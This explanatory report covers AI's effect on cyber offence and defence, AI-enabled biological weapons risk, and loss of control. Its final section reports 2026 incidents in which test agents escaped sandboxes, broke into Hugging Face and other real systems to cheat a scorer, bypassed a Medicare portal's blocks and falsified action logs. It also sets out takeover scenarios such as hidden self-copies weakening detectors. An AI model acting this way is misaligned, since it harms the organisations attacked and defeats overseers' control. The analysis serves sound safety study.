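The PHP flaws show how little time defenders can have. Roughly 70% of websites run on PHP, and the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. The Costa Rica News reports that one researcher using AI did in a week what would once have taken a specialised team months. A cloud provider saw an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. After the public disclosure on 21 October, the security company Cloudflare saw attempts rise into the millions, though The Straits Times adds that it is unclear whether the attackers used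 AI.

The time attackers take to exploit a software flaw appears to be falling, but the published figures need care. The Costa Rica News cites both Mandiant and Verizon for the same decline, from 63 days in 2018 to about seven in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the company's own investigations, while Verizon compiles breach data from many organisations. Two separate measurements are unlikely to match so exactly, so one report may be quoting the other, or the newspaper may have mixed them up. Its wording for Mandiant's figure, "under seven days", is also ambiguous, because the average can be negative when attackers exploit flaws before the patch comes out. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a similar trend less precisely, with the time from disclosure to attack falling from weeks to days in the second half of 2025.

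Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon findings reported by the same newspaper.

Better AI could make this worse for a while, even if only defenders had it. Suppose an organisation has to install 50 patches a year and takes 43 days to install each one. On average, it has 50 × 43/365, or about six, publicly known flaws open at any time. If AI helps developers find and patch ten times as many flaws, that average rises to about 59. The organisation would have to install each patch in just over four days to get back to six.

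Installing updates faster is also risky, since a faulty update can stop a hospital system or a production line. Eurasia Review's analysis therefore recommends that operators decide in advance how to restrict access to vulnerable equipment while they test a patch. It also suggests measuring how long a service stays exposed after a warning, which a quarterly count of installed patches does not show.

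### Why defence could win later

Software owners have two advantages that should grow with time. They can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and an old program contains a finite number of flaws. Once they fix a flaw and everyone installs the patch, attackers can no longer use it.

Suppose the software a country depends on contains 1,000 serious flaws. Each year its owners remove half of the existing flaws, and new code adds 100. The numbers are invented, but the rule is general:

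flaws next year = (1 − share removed) × flaws this year + new flaws

| Year | Calculation | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 + 100 | 600 |
| 2 | 300 + 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 200 + 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 150 + 100 | 250 |
| Long run | 100 + 100 | 200 |

The number settles at 200 because owners then remove 100 flaws a year, as many as new code adds. In general, the long-run number equals the flaws added each year divided by the share removed each year. Better AI could lower it further by helping owners remove a larger share and write code with fewer mistakes.

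In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more general reason to expect a bad period followed by a better one. The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or limit the harm. They built simple models of land invasions and of attacks on software flaws to study how this balance changes as both sides invest more. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In the invasion model, a larger army can exploit the gaps that a defender with few troops leaves along a border, but a defender with enough troops can cover the whole line.

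In a simple model, a piece of software has 100 flaws. Attackers and owners each have a probability p of finding any given flaw, independently of one another, and owners fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use, on average, 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attackers find | Flaws they can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
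| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

If AI gradually raised both sides' chance of finding each flaw from 1% to 99%, attackers would do best in the middle. At 10%, owners have missed nearly everything the attackers find, and at 90% they have already fixed most of it. However, a single flaw may be enough for an attack, and even at 99%, attackers have a 63% chance of holding at least one usable flaw. This falls to about 10% only if both sides find 99.9% of flaws, so in theory defence has to be extremely thorough to provide real safety.

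Attackers and software owners may not gain AI capabilities at the same pace. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give owners a head start by releasing Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software first. In its assessment of the model that month, Anthropic wrote that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers released models carelessly. It expected defenders to benefit more in the long term, partly because they could remove flaws before new code reached customers. Anthropic sells the tools that defenders would use, so it is not a neutral forecaster, but its prediction agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe's earlier theory. The head start was short, because by May AISI had found GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview.

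### What could keep the number of flaws high

The stock model assumes that owners can repair every flaw, but some equipment never receives updates because its manufacturer has closed or its operators will not risk interrupting it. If 200 of the original 1,000 flaws are in such equipment, the total falls to 700, 550 and 475 in the first three years and settles at 400, twice the level reached when every flaw can be repaired. If ten of the 100 new flaws each year are also in such equipment, the total eventually rises by ten a year without limit.

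In October 2026, attackers took over neglected refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets and set some of them to extreme temperatures. A second wave in early November reached more than 100 sites in at least ten other European countries. Investigators have not confirmed how the attackers got in, and Eurasia Review's analysis notes that there is no public evidence of AI involvement. But the same research found thousands of similar devices directly reachable over the internet, and AI agents could search for and attack them far more cheaply than people can.

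New code could also arrive faster than owners can fix it. With 500 new flaws a year instead of 100, the total in the example stays at 1,000. If new flaws instead start at 100 a year and increase by 10% annually, the total falls to about 295 in the fifth year and then begins to rise. AI makes programmers more productive, so the outcome depends heavily on how many flaws per line its code contains. Five times as much code with a fifth as many flaws per line would add the same number of flaws.

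Finally, people and procedures have weaknesses that no patch can remove. An attacker with a stolen password can enter a system whose software works perfectly. Criminals with limited programming skills used AI to create EvilTokens, a service that sold other criminals the means to trick people through email. The Straits Times reports that it affected 10,000 organisations in 120 countries in six months, before Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September 2026. Help Net Security reports that hackers, probably North Korean, have used fake recruiter profiles with AI-generated photographs to get into cryptocurrency companies. Better login systems can reduce these risks, but someone still has to be able to reset a password or approve a payment, and an attacker can try to deceive that person.

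### Estimating the risk

Few researchers have tried to quantify these mechanisms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 50 groups making 20 attempts each, with a 2% success rate and damage of $500,000 per success, would cause an expected $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the total would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), so several modest improvements could together cause a large change in risk.

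Murray and colleagues first used past cases and intelligence on attackers to estimate each risk with little or no use of AI. They then estimated how the four factors would change if models reached certain scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine human experts made these estimates for one of the nine attacks. Language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked those estimates for implausible values. The researchers ran many random simulations to carry the uncertainty in each factor through to the total.

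In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with 2025 AI than without AI. It rose significantly further at "saturation", when AI can reliably do every task in both tests. AI contributed to the risk through all four factors and did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

The method has severe limits. The human experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more about harder test tasks. The simulated experts often expected a smaller increase in risk than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. An AI that saturates two hacking tests is also far short of one that transforms society, so their comparison covers the rise in risk before transformative AI but does not cover whether the risk falls later.

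Withers looks further ahead and gives three reasons why attackers might keep their advantage. His September 2025 report is a review and projection rather than a measurement, and its description of autonomous attacks as a nascent ability is already out of date. The first reason is the cost of running the best AI. If a thorough AI search cost $10,000 per system, a company with 1,000 systems would have to spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could choose 20 and spend $200,000. This advantage shrinks if many companies use the same software, because one search by the developer then protects every customer that installs the patch. But attackers may not pay for their AI. Help Net Security reports that some have broken into cloud accounts and used the owners' access to AI models, in some cases costing the victims over $100,000 in a single day.

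The second reason is that AI could carry out a complete attack at machine speed. States could then use cyberattacks to support an invasion more effectively than Russia did in 2022, and people would have less opportunity to calm a conflict once it began. The third reason is that AI's mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. A defensive system that wrongly shuts down a power station harms the people it is meant to protect, while a reckless attacker can tolerate a failed attempt or damage to bystanders. Withers still thinks the balance is not predetermined, and he recommends investing in AI that helps defenders more than attackers.

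His second reason matters most for severity. NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack on Ukrainian businesses that spread around the world, caused over $10 billion in damage without modern AI. The PaperCut campaign reached hundreds of organisations, but GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker intended to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to others. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of the danger. If repairs cut successful attacks by 80%, but each did six times as much damage because hospitals, factories and armies relied more on software, the expected loss would still be 20% higher.

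## Biological attacks by small groups and states

Vaccinating people is slower than patching software, because a vaccine has to go through trials, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. An infectious disease also keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped, so one successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The later stage of the cyber case, in which defenders repair weaknesses faster than attackers can use them, may therefore come much later in biology, or never. Dario Amodei, a former biologist, considers biological weapons the greatest concern because they are so destructive and hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

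### Fearon on weapons for small groups

James Fearon doubts that AGI will overturn nuclear deterrence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he expects AGI's bigger effect on physical security to be giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. He includes chemical and radiological weapons, but pathogens are the extreme case because they can spread by themselves.

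Such attacks have been very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. As an invented example, suppose one person in a million has the motive, one in 100,000 has the ability, and the two are unrelated. Among eight billion people, 8,000 would have the motive, but on average only 0.08 would have both. If AI raised the share with the ability to one in 1,000, that average would rise to eight. This illustrates why Amodei worries about AI that makes its intelligence available to malicious people of average ability. A small improvement would matter much less. If AI made 40% more people capable, the average would rise only from 0.08 to 0.11.

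Fearon concedes that an attacker who knows how to make a weapon must still produce it in quantity and deliver it, and that a large operation is easier for the authorities to detect. These obstacles are greatest for weapons that do not spread from person to person, because the attacker needs enough material to reach every victim. Fearon fears that AGI could make it easy to invent highly infectious agents, which would need neither mass production nor wide delivery.

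He is slightly less worried about states. A state that uses biological weapons risks retaliation and may infect its own population, and arms control agreements can also restrain it. But some states have invested heavily in biological weapons research, and Fearon finds no agreed explanation for why they have not used these weapons more often.

AI could weaken both restraints. A government that could develop a vaccine quickly and in secret might protect its own people before an attack. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible, and a Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* warns that AI could design agents that existing methods cannot trace. Fearon doubts that anyone could easily make a pathogen that harms only a chosen population, because human genes vary so much and immune systems are so complex.

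### A laboratory trial with novices

Well before AI transforms society, it could make it easier for attackers to reproduce known biological threats, since this requires existing knowledge and practical skill. Creating a new threat requires original research, so that danger would probably become serious only once AI could do much of the research itself.

AI already does very well on written tests of known biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts scored an average of 22% on the parts they took, novices using language models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices therefore failed to use much of the models' knowledge.

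In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to use it.

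The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The results for separate tasks were more favourable to AI:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Kept a cell culture alive to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |
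| Expected success in the central tasks, according to the plan for the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately harmed performance or greatly improved it. If the same factor applied independently to three tasks in a row, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). The main result shows no sign of such an increase, but too few people succeeded to rule one out. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting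 a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's implications for later models depend on why the tested models helped so little. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from practice and from working beside someone experienced, much as in plumbing or surgery. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. But the models also made mistakes that novices could not recognise. According to Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Developers can probably correct wrong answers faster than a beginner can acquire years of practice, so the trial is less reassuring about later models than it would be if lack of practical skill had been the only problem.

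The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. A real attacker would have to connect the steps, but could also work in a team, take more than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. By autumn 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models.

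### Thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic's safety rules also distinguish between known and new weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on abilities and risks published with the model, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

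This does not contradict the trial, because Opus 5 appeared about a year after the models that Hong and colleagues tested, and a company may apply precautions without proof that novices can turn a model's advice into a weapon. There is also direct evidence that some of the advice is worrying. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the *New York Times* that a chatbot he tested had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

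Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, is harder to interpret because the company has reworded it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold once referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, but now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears more demanding. In June 2026, the company judged that its model Mythos 5 was still below the threshold, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

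Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that this finding depends on tests that people have to carry out. Such tests are probably more realistic than automated ones, but they take time. If developers release new models every few months, a dangerous ability may exist for a while before a slow test reveals it.

AI can already design simple biological systems that work. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August 2026 that AI had composed complete genomes, 16 of which became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. Such viruses may be useful against infections that resist antibiotics. Designing an agent that could cause a pandemic would be much harder, because the agent would also have to spread between people and overcome their immune systems. Fearon cites a 2025 review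 that found experts divided on whether anyone could effectively design such an agent.

Novel weapons could be difficult to control even if only a few companies still have general AI. According to the same article, a fairly small model trained on biological data can design such viruses or toxins. A government that monitors only the largest data centres could therefore miss such a model.

### Forecasts of an epidemic caused by people

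The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers. The last column is calculated rather than forecast, and shows the cumulative risk over ten years if the annual risk stayed the same.

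| Scenario | Annual risk | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the written test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same ability, but with safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The safeguards would keep frontier models closed and hard to jailbreak, and require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Experts judged that together these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of added risk, or almost 90%, if they work. Users can still get around some filters, and one expert quoted by SFist likened current protection to a "flimsy wooden fence". Closed models also help only during the adaptation buffer, before similar abilities become widely available. Checks on DNA orders would still help after that. The United States imposed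 new rules on these orders in autumn 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

OpenAI's o3 had met one condition in the table, matching the top virologists, by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. If the experts' forecasts are taken literally, their median estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. But later that year, before the results of the laboratory trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate for an outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, under a slightly broader definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The participants were a different group, so the two surveys do not show that anyone changed their mind. They do suggest that a high test score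 is a poor substitute for knowing what people can do with the model.

The 77 respondents had expected AI to help much more in the trial than it did. Their median forecast was a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without it. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if 25% of participants in a future trial succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median answer was 0.7%. Respondents thus expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid discovery.

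Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI's progress on written tests and overestimated its effect in the laboratory. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Anyone who expects AI to improve rapidly will think these figures are too low, but only another trial can test them.

A separate model gives a similar range for lone attackers. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a complex pathogen and also significantly improves attack planning. The result would be about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of nearly two million deaths per epidemic.

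All these forecasts are highly uncertain. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the initial risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The forecasts also concern the next few years and particular abilities, so we cannot infer from them whether the danger would fall if both attackers and defenders had transformative AI.

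### What better defence would require

Defenders have little time to respond to an epidemic because it can grow exponentially. If 100 infections doubled every week, there would be about 1.6 million after 14 weeks. If governments responded a fixed time after detecting the outbreak, detecting it four weeks earlier would mean one-sixteenth as many infections when the response began.

Better AI could search hospital records or sewage samples for early signs of an outbreak, but people would still have to collect and test the samples. Surveillance has to continue in years without an outbreak, and officials have to act on a warning before they are certain. Getting vaccines quickly also depends on more than designing them quickly. Scientists designed the first COVID-19 vaccines within weeks of learning the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but most of the year passed before regulators authorised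 any. A perfect design from an AI would have saved little of that time. AI might help choose better candidates and plan trials, but researchers would still have to observe how people reacted to the vaccines, and factories would have to produce billions of doses.

| Defence | How AI could help | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Recognise unusual patterns and unfamiliar genetic sequences | Regular samples, laboratories, shared data, a government willing to act |
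| Protective equipment | Improve designs and plan distribution | Stocks bought in advance, a good fit, people who wear it |
| Air cleaning | Find better devices and the best places for them | Installation in millions of buildings, power, maintenance, safety tests |
| Vaccines and treatments | Design candidates and shorten research | Trials, factories, distribution, public trust |

Protective equipment and cleaner air can work against an airborne disease that nobody has identified yet. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If masks prevent half of these infections and cleaner air prevents half of the rest, each person infects only 0.75 others on average (3 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection would bring about 56 new cases with both measures and 59 million with neither, ignoring immunity. If each person would otherwise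 infect R others, defenders must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections to shrink the outbreak. That is two-thirds for R = 3 and seven-eighths for R = 8, so a good defence could still fail against a pathogen that spreads more easily. Neither measure would do much against a disease that spread mainly through food or insects.

Recent British investments show that computing and construction progress at different speeds. In October 2026, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab for early detection and faster vaccines and treatments. The announcement, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, promises £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute mainly computing, use of their models and technical support. The £1 billion National Biosecurity Centre, announced in June 2025, will not begin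 operating until 2033–34, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm*. On Brundage's forecast, digital AGI would arrive about six years before the centre opens.

Governments can shorten this gap by building vaccine factories before an emergency. The UK government reports that Moderna's new vaccine factory at Harwell has opened. An operating factory can switch to a new vaccine much faster than anyone can build a factory, though it still needs a tested vaccine to make.

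### Would attackers keep their advantage?

Defences often have to work in many places for years, whereas an attacker can choose one time and place. Blocking 90% of ordinary cyberattacks may prevent most of the damage, but blocking 90% of attempts to start a pandemic is less reassuring if a single remaining attempt can kill millions. If 100 groups each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. A defence that cut each group's chance to 0.1% would reduce this to 9.5%, which is a large improvement but still alarming. Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory that growing investment eventually favours defence offers limited comfort here, because it applies only if defenders can cover nearly every gap.

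Attackers' biggest practical problem, the need for laboratory skill, could also become smaller. People can already outsource parts of laboratory work, and machines may eventually do most of it. Attackers would then no longer need that skill themselves, which would greatly weaken Olvera's argument about it. New knowledge adds to the danger, since nobody can withdraw instructions that have become public.

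Attackers would still have to obtain materials, use equipment and avoid mistakes, even if AI can design a weapon for them. DNA suppliers and automated laboratories can refuse suspicious orders. A state can also spend far more on defence than a small group can spend on an attack, and the masks, filters and factories it pays for would protect people against many pathogens, so it does not have to predict exactly which one will be used. An attack would also be less tempting if the likely result was a small outbreak that health workers could contain.

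This reply is persuasive for small groups if the defences are in place. It is weaker for states, which can build their own laboratories, avoid commercial suppliers and study an opponent's defences before choosing a weapon. Controls on suppliers also need cooperation between countries, because a buyer refused in one country could try another. Fearon hopes that the United States and China will see a common interest in preventing proliferation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But he adds that biology is much harder to monitor, because broad access to the same science and tools brings enormous benefits.

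The probability of an attack with a known pathogen could therefore peak before or during the transformation, when AI can already guide a novice but governments have not yet installed the defences. Novel weapons could make the worst possible attack more severe afterwards, even if attacks became less likely. The wait for defences would be especially dangerous if automated laboratories became common before the slower work on buildings, stockpiles and vaccine factories was finished. Governments can begin that work without advanced AI, and it would also save lives in natural epidemics.

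## AI systems acting outside human control

AI systems can do harm that nobody ordered, so governments cannot prevent it only by deterring or catching people such as terrorists who plan to release a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down AI systems that act against their intentions. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organisations during tests run by the agents' developers. The developers had not intended this, but they stopped the agents and the known damage was limited. These incidents may be early forms of a danger that becomes much worse after transformative AI, or faults that engineers will learn to prevent while AI is still fairly weak.

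### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents found ways to message each other and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

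OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, but over 90% of the 533 active there as the attack gathered pace took part.

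Judging by the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, the agents' motive was to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject such answers, so they searched Hugging Face for information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

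The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. These were apparently small tests of ways to fool the scorer, so press reports that agents falsified logs to hide the break-in are mostly wrong about the purpose. The same techniques could still have misled human investigators.

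According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

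Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about activity in its network. By then, agents using a second unreleased model had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's machines, with the help of material left by earlier agents. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, but found one more version still running six days later.

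### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The models treated real computers as part of the exercise, at least at first.

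In the third case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. After the statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the site's restrictions. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

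| Incident | Scale | Apparent motive | Known harm | Discovery and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | About 700 agents | To learn how to cheat on a test | Access to 41 servers, passwords and limited internal data | Hugging Face noticed within days and OpenAI after nine. Both rebuilt the affected systems. |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Six runs, three organisations | To complete a simulated break-in | Access to several hundred rows of one organisation's data; malicious software on 15 systems | Anthropic found the earliest case after about three months. The software was online for about an hour. |
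| Medicare portal, June | One reported agent | To answer a research question | Access to general statistics and file names | OpenAI noticed after 54 days. The minister asked officials to move the data to a safer site. |

Victims often did not notice the intrusions. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected them, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why government systems did not detect theirs, so other cases may remain undiscovered. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

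People regained control fairly easily because the agents did not try to stop them. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that their passwords had stopped working and waited for the service to return. Luck also helped, because many agents, including the most important coordinators, had all stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them unexpectedly. The recovery is therefore weak evidence of how people would fare against AI that was trying to keep running.

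### When weakness no longer protects people

A developer can argue that a system is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. If a system becomes too capable for this argument to hold, the developer has to show instead that outside controls will contain the system, that it will behave well even though it could do great harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

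Some dangers from AI systems acting outside human control arise earlier than others. OpenAI acknowledges that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can already break into multiple computer systems. But today's models need people to run power stations, replace broken chips and build data centres, so destroying humanity would also destroy what keeps them running. Transformative AI could remove this protection if it controlled enough robots and factories.

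The chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe is roughly the chance that it attempts something catastrophic multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. In the following invented example, the stronger system is much less likely to make such an attempt.

| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 50% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
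| Stronger system | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

The stronger system is ten times less likely to make an attempt, but a catastrophe is a hundred times more likely. Developers would have to reduce the chance of an attempt to 0.05% to bring the risk back to the earlier level. Risk can therefore rise even while the behaviour of AI systems steadily improves, if their power grows faster.

People will also depend more on AI to check other AI. Wijk and colleagues could not have read 1.2 million message-board entries in the time they had, so they spent about $400,000 on computing to analyze them with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that they believe a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

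Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of such actions get past all of them. If they are copies of one model and share its blind spots, the figure could be as high as 10%.

Shutting a system down may also become too harmful once people depend on it. OpenAI could switch off its research model because no customer relied on it. A hospital or electricity company that had used AI for 20 years might no longer employ anyone who could do the work without it. Its managers might then tolerate suspicious behaviour because a shutdown would certainly harm people, while the danger from the AI was uncertain. A powerful enough system could also make its control permanent or kill everyone, leaving people no chance to correct their mistake.

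### Two paths to a takeover

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, gives reasons to expect trouble soon after AGI. He starts with AI that can do AI research as well as a laboratory's best researchers. Its developer could run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of such researchers at once. He cites experts who think this could shorten the time from AGI to superintelligence to between a few months and a few years.

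Bengio argues that an AI agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it is less likely to achieve the goal if someone turns it off. It might copy itself to many computers and influence people through persuasion, threats or cyberattacks. Once it depended less on human labour, it might try to eliminate humans. He argues that developers have no highly reliable way to guarantee safety and that a race to AGI makes a rogue AI more likely, though he does not claim that this outcome is certain. He cites a survey of nearly 3,000 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These figures reflect the researchers' judgment, as there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability.

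The Hugging Face agents behaved differently from the agent in Bengio's argument. Some ended their own runs early to collect information for the others, which is the opposite of self-preservation. But when one agent was running out of computing budget, it passed its notes to another with far more, which continued the work. A goal can therefore persist even if no single agent does, which may be enough for Bengio's argument.

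Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes how a takeover could begin inside an AI company. First, agents secretly keep copies of themselves running on the company's computers. Then they weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company hands more of its work to these models, the group gains control of the company and of future AI. Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Her forecast is about capability, so it could be correct even if nobody has found such a group by then.

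She also wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. This is an impression, since there is no agreed way to measure the distance. The later steps are also harder. A reader of her essay listed several ways AI might seize power, including a robot coup and a biological attack, and doubted that most would be available within six months. In Cotra's account, the group might be able to take military power because governments and armed forces had already come to depend on AI.

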